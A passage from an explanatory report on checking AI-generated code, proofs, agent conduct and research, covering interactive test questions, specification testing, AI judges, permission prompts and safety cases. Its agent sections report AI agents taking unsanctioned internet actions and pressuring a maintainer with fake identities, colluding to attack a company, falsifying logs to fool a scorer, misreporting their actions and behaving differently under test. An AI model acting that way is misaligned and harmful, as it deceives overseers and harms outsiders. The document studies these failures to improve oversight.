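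6. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer and picks another test.
7. After a set number of questions, it shows the remaining programs and the tests that the user approved.

An even split is best because it eliminates half the candidate programs whatever the user answers. With 100 candidates, an even split eliminates 50, while a test that 90 pass may eliminate only ten. If every test split the candidates evenly, seven questions would reduce 100 programs to one.

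TiCoder can't ask about behavior that is the same in all the candidate programs. If every program for the clinic's reminders includes patients who have died, no test about those patients will distinguish the programs, so TiCoder won't ask about them. A mistaken answer also permanently eliminates every correct program.

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried TiCoder with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. Each programmer did three short Python tasks. Each task came with five programs, only one of them correct, and the programmer had to say which was right, if any. Programmers gave the correct verdict 40 per cent of the time with the programs alone, and 84 per cent of the time when they first answered yes-or-no questions about two tests. With the questions, they also reported less mental effort and took no longer.

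In a third version, programmers had to type the expected result. They were right 64 per cent of the time, which is not a statistically significant improvement on 40 per cent. One task was to find the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that was missing from a list. Everyone who saw the list [1, 2, 4, 6] with the answer 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer typed 3. Recognising a right result was easier than producing one, though the people who typed 3 might also have approved 3 if they had been shown it.

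The study probably overstates how much the questions would help in ordinary work. The researchers selected tests that each eliminated at least one wrong program, so anyone who answered correctly had only three or four programs left to compare. More importantly, participants received a description of what each function should do, so the experiment tested how well they applied somebody else's intent rather than whether questions help people work out their own. The tasks were also single functions, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people may find it much harder to judge tests of complex software.

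They also ran TiCoder on two larger sets of problems, with a correct program answering the questions in place of a user. On one set, the first program from GPT-4-32k was right 67 per cent of the time without questions, 82 per cent after one question and 84 per cent after five. Real users make mistakes, so the figures with questions are upper limits. Including all of the benchmark's tests in the model's instructions gave 81 per cent, slightly less than one well-chosen question. A model given a test can still write a program that fails it, but TiCoder discards any program that conflicts with an answer.

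### How to test a specification

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) uses examples to measure a specification's soundness (how well it accepts right behaviour) and completeness (how well it rejects wrong behaviour) before anyone has written a program. A sound specification should accept each example's correct output. To measure completeness, a tool alters that output in up to five ways, such as removing or adding a number, and counts how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects.

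He applied this to a specification that GPT-4 had written for the shared-elements task. It had two conditions: a number can be in the result only if it is in both lists, and no number may appear twice. The researchers who compiled the collection had reviewed the specification by hand and labelled it "strong". For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], it accepts the correct output [4, 5]. But it also accepts [4], [5] and an empty list, because neither condition requires the result to contain all the shared numbers. It scored 0.6. Replacing "only if" with "if and only if" in the first condition fixes the problem.

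At least two other specifications labelled strong had similar gaps. One was for a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required the answer to be no smaller than any of the differences, so an answer of a billion would pass for most lists.

Some specifications failed because the examples were wrong. In one example, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, and a correct specification rejected it. So when a specification and an example conflict, one of them is wrong, and a person has to decide which.

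The method could handle only 64 of the 153 specifications, partly because the tool was a simple prototype. A bigger limitation is that random alterations don't resemble the mistakes that people and models make. Dropping a random patient from the clinic's list tests whether the specification requires a full list, but not whether it excludes patients who have died. Anyone can supplement the automatic test by asking what output would meet the specification with the least work, which for the shared-elements specification is the empty list.

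### Specifications written by models

Programmers often describe a function in a comment that no machine checks. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and an open model, StarChat, to turn such comments into postconditions. They used 525 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects with both the faulty and the repaired code.

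In one project, the comment on a text-wrapping function gave the number of characters per line. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that no line may exceed that number. The function had a bug that added too much space to every line after the first, which violated the postcondition.

Across both models and two versions of the instructions, the postconditions caught 64 bugs, or about one in eight. The best combination of model and instructions caught 47, or 9 per cent. A bug counted as caught if a postcondition held in every test of the repaired code and failed in at least one test of the faulty code. Some of the tests were already known to trigger the bug, and a developer looking for an unknown bug doesn't have those.

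False alarms would also be a problem. In the best combination, 39 per cent of the postconditions accepted the repaired code, 27 per cent didn't compile, and the remaining third or so compiled but rejected correct behaviour. The researchers could identify these because they had the repaired code. Without it, a developer would have to examine each warning to find out whether the program or the postcondition was wrong. These results are for models from 2023, and newer ones presumably make fewer such mistakes.

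A postcondition can also be correct but miss most wrong programs. On a set of short Python tasks, the most common kind checked only the type of the result, such as whether it was a number, and caught 27 per cent of wrong programs on average. Postconditions that required part of the result to equal a particular calculation caught 89 per cent.

### Descriptions that generate the program

Every device on a network has to read messages from strangers, and attackers exploit mistakes in parsers, the programs that read those messages. The Linux kernel's parser for one very common type of message had a memory fault for nearly 20 years. Microsoft researchers built a language called 3D for describing message formats. A tool called EverParse turns a 3D description into a C parser, with a proof that the parser accepts exactly the messages the description allows.

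Someone still has to write the description. Microsoft's engineers took 18 months to specify a suite of its networking protocols in about 5,000 lines. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) gives this job to AI agents. One agent reads the official English standard, another writes the 3D description, and a third runs the tools and reports errors. A test generator then finds messages that a description accepts or rejects, or on which two descriptions disagree. The network analysis program Wireshark decides whether each message is valid, filling the role that the user has in TiCoder.

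3DGen produced parsers for 20 internet formats. In 11 cases it also found rules in the standards that Wireshark doesn't enforce, so Wireshark is an imperfect oracle. Two of the generated descriptions agreed with Wireshark but left out a rule that an expert's version contained. But three expert-written descriptions turned out to be wrong. Fakhoury and colleagues advise against simply copying the behaviour of an older tool, and intend 3DGen to help people refine a description and build a good set of tests.

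Network formats usually put the more significant byte of a two-byte number first, and a description can easily state the opposite order. The parser would then read 1,460 as 46,085, and EverParse's proof would still hold.

### A correct proof of an easier problem

Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős stated some of them unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 in Lean. In a discussion among Lean users, Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm first that the formal statement was right.

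Bloom replied that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem. The original, from a 1996 paper with three co-authors, is harder, and Aristotle's proof does not appear to apply to it. Aristotle solved the easier version, which Erdős published in two little-known collections in 1997. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result.

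The translation into Lean was therefore not at fault. Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, believed the Lean statement matched the version on the website, and the kernel then confirmed the proof. If there was a mistake, Erdős made it when he wrote the problem down. Bloom thinks this is possible but calls it speculation, because Erdős and his co-authors may have overlooked the easy argument. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him which version he meant.

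A surprisingly short proof of an old problem is a good reason to reread the statement. Rereading matters more as mathematicians give AI systems formal problems in bulk. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has a benchmark in which models have to prove or disprove Lean statements of 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Lean can't check whether a statement is missing a hypothesis that Erdős intended. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a model may also rewrite a question into an easier one and prove that instead. Comparing the proved theorem with a reference statement, as Anthropic's team did for Fermat's Last Theorem, catches this substitution but not a mistake in the reference.

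### Questions, criteria and rubrics

A report or a letter can't be run on test inputs, but a client can still specify much of what she wants before the work starts. Suppose the manager at the appliance company asks an agent for a report on the main causes of complaints. There are 800 complaints about a kettle, which cost £20 each to settle, and 60 about a washing machine, which cost £400 each. The kettle ranks first by number of complaints, but the washing machine ranks first by total cost, at £24,000 to £16,000.

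A clarifying question such as "Should I rank the causes by number or by cost?" is worth asking because the answer changes the report's main finding. To find such questions, the agent could adapt TiCoder's method by drafting several short outlines and comparing their conclusions. The answer to a question about the title page would change nothing important, and a manager who has to answer twenty such questions will probably pay less attention to the one that matters.

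Acceptance criteria are conditions that the client and whoever does the work agree on in advance, and that the client later uses to accept or reject the work. "The report must be thorough" is a poor criterion because two readers can disagree about whether a report meets it. The manager could instead require that the report cover every complaint from January to June, give the number and cost for each cause, let a reader trace each total to the individual complaints, and name no customers. A single table would meet these criteria. If she also wants the report to explain why the kettles fail, she has to add a criterion for that.

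Such criteria are worth putting into a rubric, or grading guide, if there are many pieces of work to grade. An expert can add conditions that the client doesn't know about. For example, an electrician writing a rubric for replies to customers would require a warning to stop using any kettle that overheats. If that warning is one of ten equally weighted items and the pass mark is 80 per cent, a reply that omits it can still pass with 90 per cent. It is safer to fail any reply without the warning, whatever its score.

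Lahiri's method for testing specifications can be adapted to rubrics. The electrician takes a good reply, removes the warning from one copy and changes the refund in another, to see whether the rubric still passes them. He also writes a good reply in an unusual style to see whether the rubric wrongly fails it. If an AI judge does the grading, he should grade some replies by hand as well, since the judge may misapply a good rubric. He should treat the first version of the rubric as a draft and revise it after trying it on real replies.

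### Has the burden gone, or only moved?

All these methods still need someone who knows what the work is for. For machine-checked arguments, *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Miranda suspects that knowing what we want is the part we can't hand over to machines.

A sceptic can reply that this only moves the burden from reading the program to reading the specification, which may be just as hard to judge. The researchers who labelled the shared-elements specification strong were experts, and other readers may find such judgements harder. Software specifications also need repeated attention. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that most changes to a program also change its specification, whereas repairing a proof leaves the theorem unchanged.

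People still have to check something, but it can be much less. The extreme case is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where they had to check one line instead of 13 million. Ordinary software rarely has such a short specification, but a user can answer five questions about sample results in a few minutes, whereas reading the program might take hours. The tests the user approves this way also remain useful when the program changes.

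Specifications can also be made easier to read. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a system for checking programs written in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. Its formal query language resembles English, so a user who doesn't know Ansible can confirm what the program should do before a verifier checks the code. The user then doesn't have to search the code for subtle errors, such as an instruction in one AI-written program that was meant to replace the setting "key" but could also overwrite a setting called "keys". On 21 tasks, the verifier confirmed 83 per cent of correct programs and identified 92 per cent of incorrect ones. These figures don't measure how reliably users notice when a query fails to match what they meant. Councilman and colleagues also acknowledge that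 a query may leave out part of the user's intent, because a request such as "create a file" doesn't mention who should own the file.

A few questions are therefore worth asking when the user will know the right answer on seeing the case, and when something brings that case up. They help much less with conditions that the user doesn't mention and the candidate programs don't reveal. To find those, the clinic might learn more by asking its receptionist what has gone wrong with past reminders than by generating another hundred tests.

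## How can the conduct of an agent be checked, and not only its result?

Suppose the manager at the appliance company asks an AI agent to refund £40 to a customer with a faulty kettle. A program can confirm that the £40 is in the customer's account. That check would still pass if the agent had also refunded the next customer on the list, opened 500 other accounts while looking for the right one, or used a colleague's password because its own login didn't allow refunds.

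If a function that removes duplicates is faulty, a reviewer can reject it before anyone runs it and it does harm. But an agent with access to a payment system changes things while it works, often before anyone sees the result. So checking its conduct also means finding out what else it changed and whether it had permission. The table shows what a reviewer could learn from five kinds of evidence in the refund case.

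| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final state of the customer's account | Whether the £40 arrived | Everything outside that account |
| Comparison of all company records before and after | A second refund or a deleted complaint | Accounts the agent only read, and emails it sent to outsiders |
| Action log | Which login the agent used and which accounts it opened | Steps missing from the log, or buried among thousands of others |
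| The agent's own report | Problems it noticed and mentioned | Anything it left out or got wrong |
| The agent's written reasoning | Why it used a colleague's login | Reasons it didn't write down |

### The final state, and everything else that changed

Scripts that inspect the final state can be very reliable when they pass a run, but they can also fail valid runs. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a manual audit of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer tasks, which found no failures among the runs the scripts had passed. But when two reviewers checked runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the scripts had failed, one counted 37 successes and the other 35. In one of these runs, the agent had typed commands instead of using the graphical interface. In another, the request was ambiguous, and the agent had added a column in position D when the script checked only C. *AgentRewardBench*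 (2025), a study of agents on websites, also found that rule-based checks reject many valid runs.

The last screen may not show the machine's final state. *VeriCUA* (2026) presents a checker that can read the machine's stored data after the agent has finished. In one example, the agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. Two other checkers passed the run, but the mistake was visible in the stored files. In another example, those two checkers failed a successful run because only the app's database could confirm that a playback queue was in the right order. The developers chose these examples, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur.

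Finding unrequested changes requires comparing the state before the run with the state after it. *Fara-1.5* (2026) does this for agents working in artificial environments. A program lists every database row that differs after the run, and an AI judge decides whether the differences match the intended change "and nothing else". This would expose the second refund. It works well because the developers control the whole database. In a company's live database, colleagues make changes at the same time, so the comparison must separate their changes from the agent's. The company also can't compare a customer's inbox before and after the run.

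A grading guide can't list every unwanted action in advance either. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, therefore have an AI judge check the run separately for side effects. An agent that buys the right product but adds a warranty nobody asked for would fail on the outcome.

### The log, the report and the reasoning

The action log can reveal mistakes that neither the result nor the changed records show. In one *VeriCUA* example, an agent had to choose a park and gave an answer that read well, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park. Two of three judges still passed the run. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for judges of long desktop tasks, points out that a judge has to determine which parts of the history matter and distinguish a run that ended properly from one that did what the user asked.

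An agent's own report is quicker to read than the log, but it is a poor substitute. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the company cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken (quoted in thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Rosset and colleagues check for false claims by scoring each run twice, with and without the relevant screenshots. A difference between the scores can show that the agent claimed something it hadn't done.

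Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which may explain a step that the log only records. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes down that intention. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. OpenAI proposes making monitorability the main criterion for letting models pass the first of several capability limits.

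Written reasoning is therefore much better evidence that an agent misbehaved than that it didn't. If the agent wrote that it was using a colleague's password because its own login didn't allow refunds, the manager has strong evidence of a deliberate violation. If the reasoning mentions nothing suspicious, she has only weak evidence that nothing happened, and that evidence gets weaker as models become harder to monitor. Training can weaken it further, because a grader that penalises bad reasoning may teach the model to write better-looking reasoning without changing what it does. OpenAI recommends hiding the reasoning from automated graders during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

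Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, raises doubts about all five kinds of evidence. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, accurate logs showing no faults in a hundred tests may still be a poor guide to its conduct at work. OpenAI's guidelines from September 2026 ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

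### How well do AI judges assess a run?

Early AI judges passed too many failed agent runs. *AgentRewardBench* tested 12 AI judges on more than 1,300 runs that experts had labelled for success, unintended side effects and needless repetition. Rosset and colleagues report that no judge exceeded 70 per cent precision, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge passed had failed. The experts agreed with each other 89.3 per cent of the time.

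Newer judges seem to do much better. The one that Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, the Universal Verifier, works roughly as follows:

1. A model writes a grading guide from the request alone, so that it can't fit the criteria to what the agent did.
2. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and selects the most relevant ones.
3. It scores the agent's work against each criterion, trusting the screenshots over the agent's claims.
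4. It looks for unrequested side effects.
5. It decides separately whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Scoring process and outcome separately matters when something outside the agent's control stops it from finishing the task. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it without a login gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. With a single score, a developer might reward the agent for a purchase that never happened or penalise it for a missing password. But full marks for process don't show that the agent stayed within its permissions unless the judge also checked for violations.

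The Universal Verifier passed 1 to 8 per cent of failed runs, while the older judges WebJudge and WebVoyager passed at least 22 and at least 45 per cent respectively. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The comparison with the older judges calls for some caution because Rosset and colleagues also created the benchmark, and because their verifier used GPT-5.2 while the older judges used older models, o4-mini and GPT-4o. The researchers attribute the gains to their design choices in combination, and say that better grading guides accounted for about half the improvement in agreement with people.

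Most of these runs were ordinary web tasks. *AgentHorizon* uses longer desktop tasks and contains 523 successful and 850 failed runs, so a judge that passed everything would misjudge 62 per cent of them. Neither set of tasks is a good test of whether a judge would notice that an agent had tried to make its log look innocent.

### Permission before, reversal after

A person can also check an action before the agent carries it out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

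The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users approved 93 per cent of permission requests. This doesn't show how many they approved without looking, because most requests may have been acceptable. Figures on automatic approval are more informative, because they count sessions in which nobody looked at individual actions before they happened. According to Resilient Cyber's summary of an Anthropic study from early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

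Another summary of the study, on the website jc-aiwiki, reports that the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent. Experienced users seem to approve fewer individual steps and intervene when something looks wrong. This is reasonable for a typical turn of 45 seconds, but the longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, and few people will watch for that long.

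Software can enforce limits on an agent's scope (what it may do, and to which systems), so that they don't depend on anyone's attention. The refund agent's login could allow refunds of up to £50 to customers with open complaints and nothing else. A programming agent can work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks it can reach. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. A limit can also be too loose to prevent some mistakes, such as the refund agent paying the wrong customer an amount within its £50 limit.

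Permission requests are most useful at the few steps where a person's answer matters. *Fara-1.5* calls these critical points and uses a separate checker to test whether the agent paused to consult the user. For example, the refund agent could ask only before payments over £50, not about every account it opens. But this relies on the agent stopping when it should, and GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued without asking.

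The company can check some actions afterwards because it can reverse them. It can restore a deleted complaint from a backup, and may be able to recover a mistaken refund. It can't unsend an email containing another customer's address, so a person or a program has to check that email before it goes out. To reverse a mistake, the company also has to find it in time and know everything the agent changed.

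### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran 122 attempts at hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 attempts. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

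Checking only whether an agent had solved its challenge would not have revealed any of this. The first sign was unusual data leaving a test machine, which AISI's security team noticed on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then read the agent's log, found the malicious proposal and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. To find out what else had happened, they ran automated scans of the logs from all the runs and had experts examine them by hand. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. Such monitoring could have blocked the actions sooner.

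The scope was also too loose. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It hadn't specifically told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty instruction made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when they had what they needed. AISI now plans tighter network controls, live monitoring, and extra checks that each task can be solved as intended.

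AISI and GitHub, which hosted the software project, removed what the agents had left behind. By then, later agents had found and used accounts and files left by an earlier one. A mistake that is easy to reverse on the first day may spread before anyone looks.

The logs did not establish what the agent believed. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed. If the agent thought it was in a fictional exercise, its actions would be weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real, but they would also show that a model can mistake real people for part of a test.

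### Reconstructing the conduct of 1,200 agents

Also in July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened, and they describe how they did it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

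The investigators had two main records. One was a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of files, so the investigators first had to work out which fragments belonged together. They identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, and estimated that the unclassified entries contained a few thousand more. The other record was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which logged the agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, and estimated the time of each action, which the transcripts didn't include.

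Having two records also let the investigators test for gaps. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because most transcripts had small pieces missing, they estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the activity. Some agents had also exchanged files elsewhere, though apparently not many.

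Many transcripts contained millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand but often had to rely on the AI analysis. The analysis contained errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it summarised.

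GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. Using a different model might have reduced this risk, but just as much of the analysis would have gone unchecked. Without AI, the investigation would have been impossible in the time available.

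At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained records that agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool an automated scorer, not people. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. A log is good evidence as long as the agent has no reason or no ability to change it. An agent that expects a score to depend on the log has a reason to change it, as it would with any other measure, so the company has to keep the log where the agent can't alter it.

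Some conclusions are much firmer than others. The messages and the transcripts both show that the agents worked together, so that finding doesn't rest on one record alone. The transcripts also contain passages in which agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway, so written reasoning was still valuable evidence. The account of why they joined is less certain, because it relies partly on anecdotes that AI agents selected and summarised. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, a full investigation that included such causes could take weeks or months.

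### Safety cases

After an incident, investigators have to work with whatever records exist, but a safety case requires developers to explain beforehand why they expect to prevent serious harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people.

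In a safety case for a training run, developers might argue that the agents can't damage outside systems. They could support this with two narrower claims: the sandbox has no route to the internet, and a monitor would stop any agent that found one. They could test the first by having strong models try to get out, and the second by counting how many planted violations the monitor catches. They also have to state their assumptions, for example that agents can't alter the logs the monitor reads. If agents can alter them, the monitor may miss an escape and investigators may later be unable to reconstruct it.

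OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Its guidelines call for transcripts that nobody can alter afterwards and for live monitoring that pauses a run if nobody responds to a serious alert in time. Because the people running the training may be too easily convinced, a member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

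By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that it monitored all internal deployments in which models use tools. It also said that the responsible approach was to train its most advanced models without live internet access. These are considerable improvements on checking a model only when training has finished, because both July incidents happened during testing, before anyone had asked the agents to do useful work.

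The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. The leaders with a veto also work for the company that any delay would hurt, although the guidelines would give auditors enough access to test the safety argument. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines require a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate a case, such as a new security hole.

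## How is AI-produced research checked?

Research is harder to check than most work because nobody has the answer in advance. The manager who ordered a £40 refund could see whether the customer had received it, but a mathematician who asks an AI system an open question may not be able to tell whether the answer is right. A reviewer usually wants to know whether the result is true, whether it is new, whether it answers the question as stated, and whether other people can understand and use it. A result can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a proof may be correct but not new, because somebody published the theorem decades ago.

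### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, nobody could prove whether a smooth flow in these equations always stays smooth or can speed up without limit. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

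On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had found a fluid flow for which the Navier–Stokes equations break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents had the proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and a spinning vortex shrinks and speeds up until the equations fail.

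The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B state that the flow stays smooth, and C and D state that it can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, which allow an outside force, so its result counts as a solution to the official problem. But A and B concern a fluid with no outside force, and the result doesn't settle whether the flow can break down in that case.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that two weeks after the announcement, few mathematicians thought the 166-page paper was wrong, mainly because the Lean code had compiled. In October, however, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the code with the paper and found that they don't match. The Lean version often puts stronger conditions on how fast certain quantities can change, so Lean may have checked only a narrower claim than the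 paper makes. In that case, the paper's claim could still be false, just as a claim that holds for every number above 100 may fail for a number between 10 and 100.

The theorem is probably true. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, whose team published a comparison of this kind on 6 October, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. Readers can rely on the code if they only want to know whether the equations can break down, but they have to check any step they want to reuse from the paper.

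She may find that difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans" and doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He expects it to help the field after serious rewriting. Mathematicians had hoped that work on the problem would produce new methods for understanding fluids, and perhaps better models of turbulence, but an answer to the prize question alone provides neither.

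This is an example of Goodhart's law. As long as people had to develop new ideas to solve a famous problem, a solution was a good sign that the field had learned something. The mathematician Terence Tao argued in an October lecture, covered in The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, that solving problems is only a means to broader ends and that pursuing it blindly now harms mathematics.

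### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced them after the company gave it about 4,000 problems. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting the stated results.

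Those 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but the error rate is unknown because nobody could have reviewed the rest in a day. Reports also conflict on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If the audit found the error, OpenAI could have run the audit before publishing, and if outside experts found it, OpenAI's own checks had missed it.

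thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, points out that the withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Nor did most of the others. In early October, 127 of the solved problems came with Lean code, or about a third of the 372, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). By late November the repository put the figure at about 42 per cent of the main results, though the two counts may not measure quite the same thing.

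Translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than writing it for people. Epoch AI, which runs a benchmark of open Erdős problems, describes a solution that relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. The 18-page paper could cite the theorem, but the Lean version had to prove it from first principles.

Human review has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, who had checked Anthropic's Fermat proof, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and that only one was formally verified. Another mathematician found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming to read.

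In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. When Lee asked OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, its reply called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Such a reply is of little use to a reviewer unless it identifies a wrong step.

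Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs without Lean code. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, Infobae reports.

The number of failed attempts affects how far anyone should trust the successes. Suppose a model correctly solves 350 of 4,000 problems, and the company's checks let through 2 per cent of its 3,650 wrong attempts. The company publishes 73 false proofs along with the 350 correct ones, so about 17 per cent of its published results are wrong. If the model had solved 350 of only 400 problems, the same checks would have let through one false proof.

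The instructions to the model may have made wrong attempts harder to spot. thezvi quotes an instruction to solve each problem completely, including those with no known solution. A model that follows it is less likely to admit that it is stuck and more likely to present a faulty argument as a complete proof.

### What the advisory group asked for

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising how AI companies were treating their field. A nine-member independent advisory group then formed, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It published its first recommendations on 29 September, a week before OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*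 describe which recommendations OpenAI followed.

| The group asked for | OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The name of the model | No name |
| The prompts | No prompts with the release |
| Computing costs | Estimates, but no times for individual problems |
| The problems attempted | The total, but not which ones the model failed to solve |
| Release through established academic channels where possible | A public repository, with rules for revisions and citations |

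OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. The group asked companies not to use mathematical results to market their models, but a company preparing to sell shares benefits from such results however it presents them. Engadget reported that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them. OpenAI had said from the start that the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue new results.

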